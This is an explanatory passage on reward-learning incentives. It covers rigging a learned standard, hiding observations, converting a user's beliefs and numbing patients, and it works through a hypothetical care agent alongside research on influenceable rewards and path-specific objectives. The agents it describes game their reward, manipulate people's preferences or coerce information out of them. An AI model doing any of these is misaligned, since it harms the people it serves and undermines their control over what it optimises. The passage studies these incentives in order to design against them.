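- If each parent independently gives either answer with probability one half, the process is unriggable, since the average is the same whoever the child asks. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent settles the career.

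A riggable learner will sacrifice reward to learn a standard on which it can score higher. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both standards, the child still asks her, because it then receives 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another policy by every standard it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads the agent to choose such a policy.

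They also trained simple agents in a gridworld version, where the agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. When both parents would have answered "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, its standard stayed an even mixture of the two possible standards, so it took the money and scored 4.9 by that mixture, but −0.1 by the doctor's standard. A carer that behaved the same way would never ask a patient a question if it could predict that the answer would lower the score it could get.

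Unriggability alone is fairly weak protection. In another of their examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win stays at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the reward because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

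An uninfluenceable process can still learn a bad standard. A rule that always returns "count the calm faces" is uninfluenceable, and a carer that follows it will mask distress. Uninfluenceability stops the carer from influencing what it learns about θ, but the designer still has to choose what θ can be and what counts as evidence for it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to make many of these choices in advance.

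### The standard the person would have given

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own reward in the envelope. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing one, because what it writes is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

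Everitt and colleagues model this with a fixed default policy, π_safe, that the designers expect to have little influence on people. The agent predicts which reward function people would have given it under π_safe and uses that function to score what actually happens. For the carer, π_safe might be to sit by the bed and read out one neutral question. Coaching a patient changes the answer they actually give but not the answer they would have given to the neutral question, so it does not change the reward function used for scoring. Claim 5 is that the agent's only instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The claim needs assumptions like those behind Claim 4: the reward function must be private, must not help to predict the state, and must score states and not itself.

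This version has a practical advantage because a counterfactual learner only has to predict people's answers. It can learn to do this from experience if people respond by the same stable mechanisms in the actual and the hypothetical case. A direct learner needs a theory of how θ produces those answers, which nobody can check against θ.

It can also ignore later corrections. Suppose a patient endorses sedation in answer to the neutral question, tries it, hates it and objects. The patient would never have tried sedation under π_safe, so the carer may keep scoring by the first answer. A direct learner may also wrongly judge a correction uninformative and dismiss it. Everitt and colleagues suggest the same safeguard as for changes to the predictive model, which is to have the agent plan as if its learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing that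 process.

Both versions leave the agent with a reason to extract information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user about their preferences. In the running example, a true answer raises the carer's expected score from 0.70 to 0.84, so the carer would accept any harm from questioning below 0.14 on the same scale. If the answer guided a hundred similar decisions, it would accept any harm below 14. If neither standard counts the distress of being questioned, the carer has no reason to stop questioning.

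### Reading what people do

A direct learner also needs a likelihood, the probability of each thing a person might say or do under each possible θ. The learner cannot get this from its data, because it never observes θ, so the designer has to supply it. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). Here value is the action's worth under θ, and a higher β means the person makes fewer mistakes.

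Everitt and colleagues note that this formula does not cover data the agent has tampered with. A coached patient does not choose words according to their value under θ. If the carer's general model correctly predicts that coaching produces endorsements, but the designer's formula treats each endorsement as sincere, the carer expects a reward of 0.98 from coaching, the same as under the design that adopts the answer. So the protection in Claim 4 depends on a likelihood that includes the agent's influence on people.

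People also depart from the assumed model for good reasons. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items of office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the person did that while the robot watched, the robot would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone will misread this kind of teaching.

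*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case where this fails. A person and a robot are building one of two block shapes. The next block must go on the side for shape A, but can go on the side or on top for shape B. The robot assumes that the person acts like an expert working alone who picks at random among equally good moves. If its initial belief in A is b, seeing a block placed on the side raises that belief to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the result stays below one half, however rational the robot takes the person to be. The robot then completes shape B whatever the person does, so a person who wants A cannot correct it by placing the block on the side.

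The problem goes away if the robot instead assumes that people choose moves with its interpretation in mind. A block on the side then means A, and a single move corrects the robot from any starting belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling a goal does not reduce the person's reward. They also assume that the person is almost perfectly rational.

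Under the more cooperative model, a robot may read lessons into the actions of someone who isn't teaching. A patient in pain who grabs the nearest button, for example, is probably not sending a carefully chosen signal. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot does worse when it makes this mistake than when it takes a teacher's actions literally.

### Helpful agents that hide things

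*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) identifies three reasons an assistant might obscure what a person sees, even when it shares that person's standard. The paper studies a version of the cooperative game in which the human and the assistant each see only part of the world. An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human strictly more information. "Strictly more" means that someone with the fuller observation could reproduce the poorer one by adding noise or dropping details, but not the reverse.

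The first reason to hide something is to pass on private information. Suppose a user is looking at a list of software versions, and the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's system but can only hide entries. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. A carer that controlled only the menu on the bedside tablet would likewise hide drugs that react badly with the patient's medicine. This reason disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the person can't see, or if it can tell them everything it knows without using any time or effort. Emmons and colleagues still expect it to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

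They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids interference, when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy. A user who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.

The second reason is to find out what the person wants. Suppose a user must choose between two computers that differ only in a minor feature, and the assistant will later make a more important choice for them. If the assistant disguises the minor choice as the important one, the user's pick reveals the preference it needs to know. A carer could similarly label one of two ordinary painkillers as a sedative and see which one the patient picks. The incentive to disguise the choice disappears if the person and the assistant can communicate freely. It also disappears if the person is willing to use the minor choice to signal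 the important preference, but they must agree on a code with the assistant and may have to give up the option they like better.

The third reason is human error. A user must pick one of two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, and a short summary tells the user only which setting is better, so its expected value is 4. For a user who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the results are

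manual: ½ × 7e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.862

summary: 4e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.928.

The manual does worse because the user sometimes learns from it that the stakes are small, and then picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. With the summary, the error rate is under 2%. A user who never made mistakes would get 4 with either. For users whose choices are close to random, the manual is at least as good. The result therefore depends on the Boltzmann model's assumption that people make more errors when less is at stake.

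Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated shopping game with 30,000 trials per setting. Each of five products had two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value was their sum. The simulated human saw one attribute of every product, and the assistant saw the other attribute of some of them. The assistant could hide products before the human chose. When the assistant had no private information, each extra product it hid lowered the reward. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant's private information increased. When the human chose almost at random and the assistant had two private observations, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for the human.

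In a hand calculation for two private observations, hiding four products raises the average value for a purely random chooser from 1.00 to about 1.21. For a chooser who always picks the best visible attribute, the average is 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 with one product hidden and 1.21 with four hidden. A competent person therefore gains very little from the assistant's filtering and loses from heavy filtering. An assistant that underestimates its user's competence will hide too much.

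Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference rather than deception because it leaves a person who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy less certain but not systematically wrong. They prove that such a person can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. The same is true of someone who has only a calibrated guess about the policy. A patient who takes the tablet at face value neither knows the policy nor has a calibrated guess about it, and would believe that the ordinary painkiller was a sedative.

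## When the agent changes the person instead of the signal

When the carer's belief is correct and its reward is linear in that belief, it expects 0.98 from Blunt, 0.70 from Treat and 0 from Mask. The carer no longer gains by hiding pain, so it numbs the patient instead. Its belief is still correct, because a patient who can't feel really has stopped suffering.

The proofs about learning a welfare standard don't apply to welfare itself. Everitt and colleagues sort most of their remedies into two kinds. One evaluates future situations with the current version of a sensitive variable, such as today's reward function. The other uses "a latent variable outside the agent's influence". Direct learning and the uninfluenceable learning of Armstrong and colleagues are both of the second kind. In both, the carer can learn the standard θ but can't change it.

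The designers built the carer to change the welfare state W, so W does not have the same protection, even though it is also latent. Without the arrow from the action to W, Treat would earn no more reward than doing nothing.

The swap test shows that this arrow creates an incentive nobody intended. If the carer takes the best action, Blunt, but W has the value it would have had under Treat, expected reward falls from 0.98 to 0.70. The carer therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the patient's welfare, as intended. If instead only the capacity to feel is changed to its value under Treat, the cause of the suffering remains, the patient feels it, and expected reward falls to 0. So the carer also has an incentive to control the capacity to feel. By the graphical test, the carer can have such an incentive on any variable on a path from the action through W to the reward, and it uses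 whichever route works best. It would choose Treat only if Treat worked more than 98% of the time.

### Relief or manipulation

Numbing a patient is often good medicine. A surgical patient agrees to an anaesthetic that wears off in hours, and a dying patient whose pain nothing else controls may ask for deep sedation. Most people would judge a carer very differently for permanently numbing someone with a curable infection, without asking, on the grounds that numbing stops pain more reliably than antibiotics do.

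The suffering ends in all three cases, so a reward computed from W is the same. The cases differ in whether the patient agreed, whether the effect is reversible and whether a cure was available. A designer could add these factors to the reward, but the carer can influence consent too. If consent earns reward, the carer has a reason to coach patients into giving it.

Numbing may also change what the patient wants. Suppose a patient holds the feeling standard, by which Treat scores 0.70 and Blunt scores 0, but once numbed would stop missing what they had lost and adopt the relief standard. By the standard the patient holds afterwards, Blunt scores 0.98, while Treat still scores 0.70 because it doesn't change the standard. Instructing the carer to satisfy the patient's own standard therefore doesn't settle which to choose, because the carer's action determines which standard the patient will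 hold.

### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model for this situation, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary decision process has one reward function. The dynamic version has a family of reward functions R_θ, and the transition rule covers both the world and the person:

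T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Here θ stands for the person's whole evaluating state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, rather than only a welfare standard. Each value of θ can be thought of as a different "self". Any self can score any event, including events that happen while the person is a different self. For example, someone sober can have a view about what should happen to them when drunk.

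A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the most reward when R_θ scores every step. If no single policy is optimal for every self the person could become, the problem is normatively ambiguous. The designer must then choose an objective U that combines the scores, and so decides which self has authority.

Including θ in the description of the world doesn't avoid that decision. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a single reward function that depends on θ either scores each moment by the person's θ at that moment, which already makes the decision, or leaves it open. A designer who has picked U can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary decision process, but doing so doesn't help them pick U.

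In the main example, an AI system can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural outlook whenever the system leaves him alone for a step.

| Who scores the action | Leave Bob alone | Expose him to conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the objective is real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H. Exposing him every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. With two steps, the totals are 20 and 0, so the system leaves him alone. With three, they are 30 and 100, so the system converts him.

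Letting Bob's initial self score everything protects natural Bob, because the system would never expose him. But if the designers first measured his preferences after someone had converted him, the system would keep him converted, and would convert him again if he recovered by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, since converted Bob will say he wants to stay as he is.

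Judging an agent by the person's initial preferences removes the reward for changing those preferences as such, but the best plan by that standard may still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate being a poet. An assistant that serves the initial Derek pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although the Derek who lives that life scores it at −10 per step.

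For this reason, Carroll and colleagues define influence more broadly than the instrumental control incentive does. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's selves evolve differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition includes side effects. A carer that numbs a patient only to end pain, but also changes the patient's standard, has an incentive for influence even if it gains nothing from the new standard.

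### The same numbers with the opposite verdict

Most readers will feel that natural Bob is the one to trust. Carroll and colleagues test that intuition with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores being left alone at +10 and being nudged at −100. A nudge makes her energised, and she then scores being left alone at −100 and being nudged at +100. Energised Diana is glad of nudges, even those she gets when she is tired.

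Diana's case has the same states, transitions and scores as Bob's. Yet many people would side with energised Diana, the changed self, and with natural Bob, the original self. No rule that uses only the states, transitions and scores can give both answers.

The cases differ in ways the model leaves out, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete enough description would separate them, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people and express it as reward. Adding the missing details helps with familiar cases, where a designer can specify that exercise is allowed and conspiracy theories are not. It helps less with a general assistant that affects people's hobbies, politics and friendships in ways nobody listed beforehand.

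### Why long horizons favour changing people

Bob's case follows a general pattern. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about problems with two possible selves, an original θ₀ and a changed θ₁. Each problem has finitely many states and policies, and outcomes are deterministic. The change happens only if the system takes a particular action, and it can't be undone.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an unlimited time, starting from state s and self θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the change. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive margin ε,

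r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that maximise real-time reward change the person.

In words, if the changed self can be kept more satisfied on average than the original self ever could be, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change. Getting there has a fixed cost, while the benefit grows with every further step, so the benefit eventually wins. (Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can recover, but the arithmetic is similar: a gain of 90 per step against a fixed cost of 200.)

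The same arithmetic applies to the carer if it looks after a patient for several days, assuming that the patient starts with the feeling standard and that the success rates are fixed daily scores. Treating the patient scores 0.70 a day. Numbing the patient permanently on the first day scores 0 that day, by the patient's original standard, and 0.98 on each later day, by the new one. Treatment scores higher over three days (2.10 versus 1.96), but numbing scores higher over four (2.94 versus 2.80). A carer that plans for four days or more therefore numbs the patient, even though the patient would have objected.

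The theorem assumes that the scores of different selves can be added together, which is open to dispute. Carroll and colleagues show how much depends on this assumption with an example in which two selves both prefer inaction to influence. The first scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the second scores them at 25 and 20. A system that maximises real-time reward still influences the person at every step except the last, because the second self gives higher scores to everything. For the same reason, giving patients a drug that made them rate every day more generously would increase the system's reward.

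A defender of real-time reward could answer that natural Bob's −100 is too small a penalty, and that he would score conversion low enough to prevent it if it were really so terrible for him. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and natural Bob could lower his again, without end.

### What changing the horizon does

If planning ahead causes the problem, a designer might make the system short-sighted. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether this helps, and Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects of a longer planning horizon.

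1. It makes more kinds of influence possible. A system trained over episodes of five steps can't learn a form of manipulation that takes ten.
2. It can make influence worth its initial cost, as happens with Bob at the third step.
3. It can reveal costs that arrive late. Clickbait raises a reader's immediate engagement but wears away trust, so a system that looks one step ahead serves it, and one that looks further may stop. This was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

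These effects can combine so that influence is the best plan only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence earns less in total than doing nothing for horizons up to 5 steps, more from 6 to 15, and less again from 16 onwards. A horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a system to discover how to make people addicted.

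It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. Suppose a recommender picks each video to maximise the predicted length of the whole viewing session. It appears short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time. But if its owners keep deploying it and retraining it on the results, each round improves the policy for the whole session. With accurate enough predictions, it ends up with the policy a long-term planner would choose.

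### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. For each one, the table shows which self does the judging, what influence the objective encourages, and in which of the Bob, Derek and Diana cases the best policy under that objective is to do nothing. Bob starts as his natural self and Diana as her tired self.

| Objective | Who judges | Influence it invites | Where it does nothing |
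|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The current self, at each step | Creating a self that gives higher scores | Derek |
| Final reward | The last self, looking back | Anything that wins the last self's approval, even over one step | None of the three |
| Initial reward | The first self | Lock-in, or a life the later self hates | Bob, Diana |
| Natural-shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | Whatever those selves want, including poetry for Derek | Bob, Diana |
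| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, but the AI may not alter how the selves evolve | None | All three |
| Myopic reward | The current self, one step ahead | Influence that pays at once, such as clickbait | Bob, Diana |
| Privileged reward | One self the designer chooses | Whatever that self wants, even its own replacement | Bob or Diana, if the designer chooses the natural or tired self |
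| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | Only influence that no self counts as worse than inaction | All three |

Several of these resemble current practice. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time approximate real-time reward, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Learning a reward model once and then optimising long conversations against it resembles initial reward.

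Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to allow good influence without defining it. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if every self gives it an expected score at least as high as that of doing nothing. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. In the example that suits it best, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own path, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

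The rule also works fairly well on the ward. An untreated patient goes on suffering and scores 0 by both standards. Treat scores 0.70 by both, so it passes. Blunt scores 0.98 by the relief standard and ties with doing nothing at 0 by the feeling standard, so it passes too. If the feeling standard counts numbness as even slightly worse than continued pain, Blunt fails and Treat remains. But every self the patient could become has a veto. If a patient might become so frightened that they prefer pain to any medicine, that self can block Treat as well, and the carer does nothing.

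### Permitting some influence

Doing nothing is a poor default for a therapist or a teacher, whose job is to change people. There is also a strong philosophical case against freezing someone's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform what a person cares about, so holding people to their present values may keep them from such experiences. It also cites Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of past, present and expected future values. Influence can also correct an earlier distortion. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, which the paper cites, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Under ParetoUD, the present self of someone committed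 to a conspiracy theory could veto such a conversation.

Tomašev and colleagues also model the cost of freezing. Each user has values V, and an assistant holds a model M of them. At every step M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The user's values move a fraction α towards M, because people absorb the outlook of an assistant they rely on, and a fraction w towards E, the values that best suit current conditions. If E moves at a steady speed v, and we leave out friends and random exploration, the rules imply that the user's values eventually trail E by

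(v / w) × (1 + α/λ).

With no assistant, the lag is v/w. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the assistant makes the lag five times as long, because it keeps pulling the user back towards an outdated picture of them. If λ is instead 1, so that the assistant updates fully at each step, the lag is only a fifth longer than with no assistant. The user may not notice the problem, since in this model people use an assistant more when M is close to V, whether or not either suits the world. Based on their analysis and simulations, Tomašev and colleagues favour alignment that adapts over time.

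That result shows the drawback of freezing values, but it doesn't show that following them as they change is safe, because the assistant in the model never tries to make V easier to satisfy. A carer rewarded according to an up-to-date description of its patient would be maximising something close to real-time reward. The model also includes a correct answer, E, which a ward doesn't have.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to permit influence within limits. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and that influence is natural and unavoidable. Their proposed system maximises an estimate of the person's true experienced well-being over a whole course of events, subject to five constraints. This well-being covers both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences.

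1. Inner coherence. People have immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and deeper values. The total conflict among these layers over time must stay below a tolerance.
2. Reflective endorsement. The person at the end, looking back, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. Bounded influence. At each time t, the system compares the person's expected preferences under its policy with those under a baseline policy. The distance Δₜ must never exceed a limit δ, and the sum of Δₜ over time must not exceed a budget B.
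4. Epistemic integrity. The system must not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape preferences.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty. The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The second constraint doesn't stop the carer from numbing a patient who valued feeling, because the patient won't regret it once numb. Final reward has the same weakness. The fifth constraint might stop the carer if the carer is unsure what the patient wants. The third would do so more directly. Suppose the patient's preference state is the weight they give to being able to feel, and numbing lowers it from 1 to 0. A limit of 0.5 on the change would forbid the numbing.

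The same limit forbids therapy that raises a depressed patient's wish to live from 0.2 to 0.9, if the baseline is no intervention. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, and suggest a human tutor as the comparison for education. If the baseline is a good human therapist who would have achieved the same change, the distance is zero and the therapy is allowed. But whoever picks the baseline is then deciding which changes are good.

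The formula has other consequences that a designer might not expect. Because the budget adds up the distance at every step, a permanent shift of 0.1 exceeds a budget of 1 at the eleventh step, even if the shift came about gradually. And because the formula compares averages, it could show no influence from a system that is equally likely to push someone strongly in either direction. Both problems can be fixed, but the baseline and tolerances can't be chosen by formula, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such choices are normative.

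Other proposals look at how a change came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control to language models in everyday use, gives criteria for judging when a conversation has distorted someone's values. A user who reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result is authentically their own counts as having learned something. So does a user whose view shifts because the AI corrected a factual mistake. The criteria capture much of the difference between teaching and manipulation, and a reviewer can apply them to a transcript. They are less reliable as a reward, because someone an agent has thoroughly changed will also feel that the new view is their own.

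*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) therefore argues that the more power a system has over what people want, the weaker their choices are as evidence of their welfare. It calls for reflective endorsement, disclosure, the ability to contest and reverse a change, and independent measures of well-being, with stricter demands on more powerful systems. Reversibility is especially useful on the ward, because if the carer can only use numbing that wears off within a day, the patient will be able to feel again and object.

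### Would an objective standard escape the problem?

Much of the difficulty comes from letting the person's preferences define welfare, so a designer might define it another way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can fare well or badly, reviews the three kinds of welfare theory that philosophers usually distinguish. Hedonism identifies welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories name goods, such as friendship or knowledge, that may benefit people even if they don't care about them.

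A powerful agent can exploit each theory in a different way. Under a desire theory, it can replace demanding desires with easy ones. That wouldn't work under hedonism, and Blunt would score lower because numbness also removes pleasure. But a drug that replaced pain with constant bliss would get the highest score. This resembles the experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any pleasant experience they like, which philosophers use to argue that welfare includes more than how life feels.

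An objective list does better because its standard stays the same whatever the patient comes to want, so the carer gains nothing by changing what the patient wants. The list can also include the capacity to feel. If that capacity has weight k and the absence of suffering has weight 1 − k, Treat, which always preserves feeling, scores 0.70(1 − k) + k, and Blunt scores 0.98(1 − k). The carer chooses Treat once k exceeds about 0.22.

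In Carroll and colleagues' terms, though, an objective list is a privileged reward, and someone has to write it. The carer still has an incentive to change the person in whatever way raises the total. If the list omits memory, and a drug that damages memory works 99% of the time without dulling feeling, the carer will prefer that drug to Treat. A designer can add memory to the list, but only after noticing the problem. Designers can also exclude chosen causal routes from the objective, an approach known as path-specific objectives.

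Objective lists used in practice also tend to include subjective items. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should aim at human flourishing as well as avoiding harm. The research it draws on counts life satisfaction, meaning and purpose as parts of flourishing, along with health, character and close relationships. An agent can raise someone's life satisfaction by lowering their expectations, so including life satisfaction brings back the incentive that the objective list was meant to remove.

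A list can also override the person. With k at 0.3, the carer would refuse sedation to a patient who has thought it over and wants it. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism and distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets or enforces those goals. Diana could sign up for the trainer on a day when she feels energetic, and so authorise its later nudges. This would handle her case better than any of the eight objectives, because she would consent before the trainer had any influence over her. Consent is harder to rely on when a carer has looked after a patient for months, because the carer may have shaped what the patient wants before the patient agrees to be numbed.

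## Removing incentives by excluding some causal routes

A designer who adds the capacity to feel to a list of goods has to decide how much it is worth. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to avoid that decision. Under their approach, the carer gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing that capacity.

The method is meant for delicate states, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give several reasons why specifying a reward can be hard. It may be wrong to rank the state's values at all, as with a user's political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may forbid rewarding the state, as with a market price. If the state is the code that computes the reward, the agent may be able to switch off any penalty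 for changing it.

### Holding one variable at its default

Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. An ordinary agent maximises E[U(a, Z_a)], where Z_a is the value Z takes after action a. A path-specific objective replaces that value with the one Z would have had under the default:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)].

The rest of the world responds to the real action. (The full definition also subtracts the default's utility, which is the same for every action and so doesn't change their ranking.) The score never uses the agent's own effect on Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z under the swap test.

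The designer still has to estimate Z_ā, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to do it.

- **Policy baseline.** Simulate how Z would evolve if a trusted default policy were in charge. This is the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system.
- **State baseline.** Write down a rule for how Z tends to change without interference.
- **Fixed state.** Assume that Z keeps its present value.

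The choice of state baseline matters for a patient waking from an anaesthetic. If the baseline holds the patient's state fixed, the patient is expected to stay numb, so the carer has no reason to prepare pain relief for the evening. The carer would have a reason if the baseline included the usual recovery time.

In all three methods, the assumed value must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, worked out an earlier version that used the agent's own behaviour as the default. In one example, an AI system earns one point per paperclip if nobody presses its shutdown button, and 10 points for shutting down immediately if somebody does. Making 10 paperclips causes somebody to press the button. If the system plans to shut down, nobody presses the button, but making paperclips would score higher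 if the button is assumed to stay unpressed. If it plans to make paperclips, somebody presses the button, but shutting down would score higher if the button is assumed to be pressed regardless. The only consistent plan is to choose between the two at random with equal probability, and the system then actually scores 0 whichever it picks. Choosing the default in advance avoids this circularity.

Several remedies from earlier sections fit the same formula. Scoring the future with today's reward function is a fixed-state method, and counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline.

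### The person on the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can barge the person into the river, which earns 0, and then take the short way.

A path-specific agent with a fixed-state default plans as if the person will stay on the path. It therefore expects the short way to remain blocked even if it barges, so it takes the long way.

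| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary reward | Path-specific score | Reward with a penalty of 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last column shows what the designer really wants. In a case this simple, the designer could write the penalty into the reward, but for a delicate state nobody knows what the penalty should be.

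The error-prone agent sometimes barges by accident. The person is then already in the river, so the agent treats that as the new fixed state and takes the short way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think this flexibility is often desirable, but it is less attractive on the ward. A fixed-state carer that had numbed a patient by mistake would take the numbness as given, so it would have no reason to restore feeling or treat the underlying illness.

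### Recommenders that change their users

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender system from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks learn to predict what each user will click, and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and by assumption all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. This selection favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable.

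Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, since earning loyalty through good service seems acceptable. They changed the selection score to count the clicks a recommender would have received if preferences had followed a default. They tried all three kinds of default, using random recommendations as the policy baseline, and ran 100 random seeds.

All three defaults slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users grow fonder of anything they are shown. An accurate recommender causes more, because it shows people the same topics repeatedly.

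Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had tried a different remedy called context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that each recommender benefits less from the changes it causes. It worked in their simple tests but not in the recommender simulation. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried it, drift was slower at first but ended up greater, because swapping also made the recommenders more accurate.

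### The carer with feeling held at its default

Suppose the carer's designers classify the capacity to feel as delicate and hold it intact, as it would be if the carer did nothing. Treat works on the cause of the suffering, so it still scores 0.70 under a reward for correct belief. Blunt works only by reducing the capacity to feel, so with that capacity held intact, the suffering continues and Blunt scores 0. Mask still scores 0.

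The designers could also apply the method to a reward for a calm face by excluding the channel between the person's state and their expression.

| Reward | Excluded routes | Treat | Blunt | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm face | None | 0.66 | 0.884 | 0.95 |
| Calm face | Capacity to feel | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Calm face | Capacity to feel and channel | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct belief | None | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0 |
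| Correct belief | Capacity to feel | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

With both routes excluded, even the observed-signal reward favours Treat. So designers can also stop masking without rewarding inferred welfare. But to exclude the channel, they must know what the face would have shown without the drug, and they need much the same knowledge to estimate welfare correctly.

The score of 0 for Blunt describes a hypothetical patient who received the same treatment but can still feel, not the actual patient, who is numb and has stopped suffering. No bedside sensor can measure the hypothetical patient's welfare, so the reward has to come from a model.

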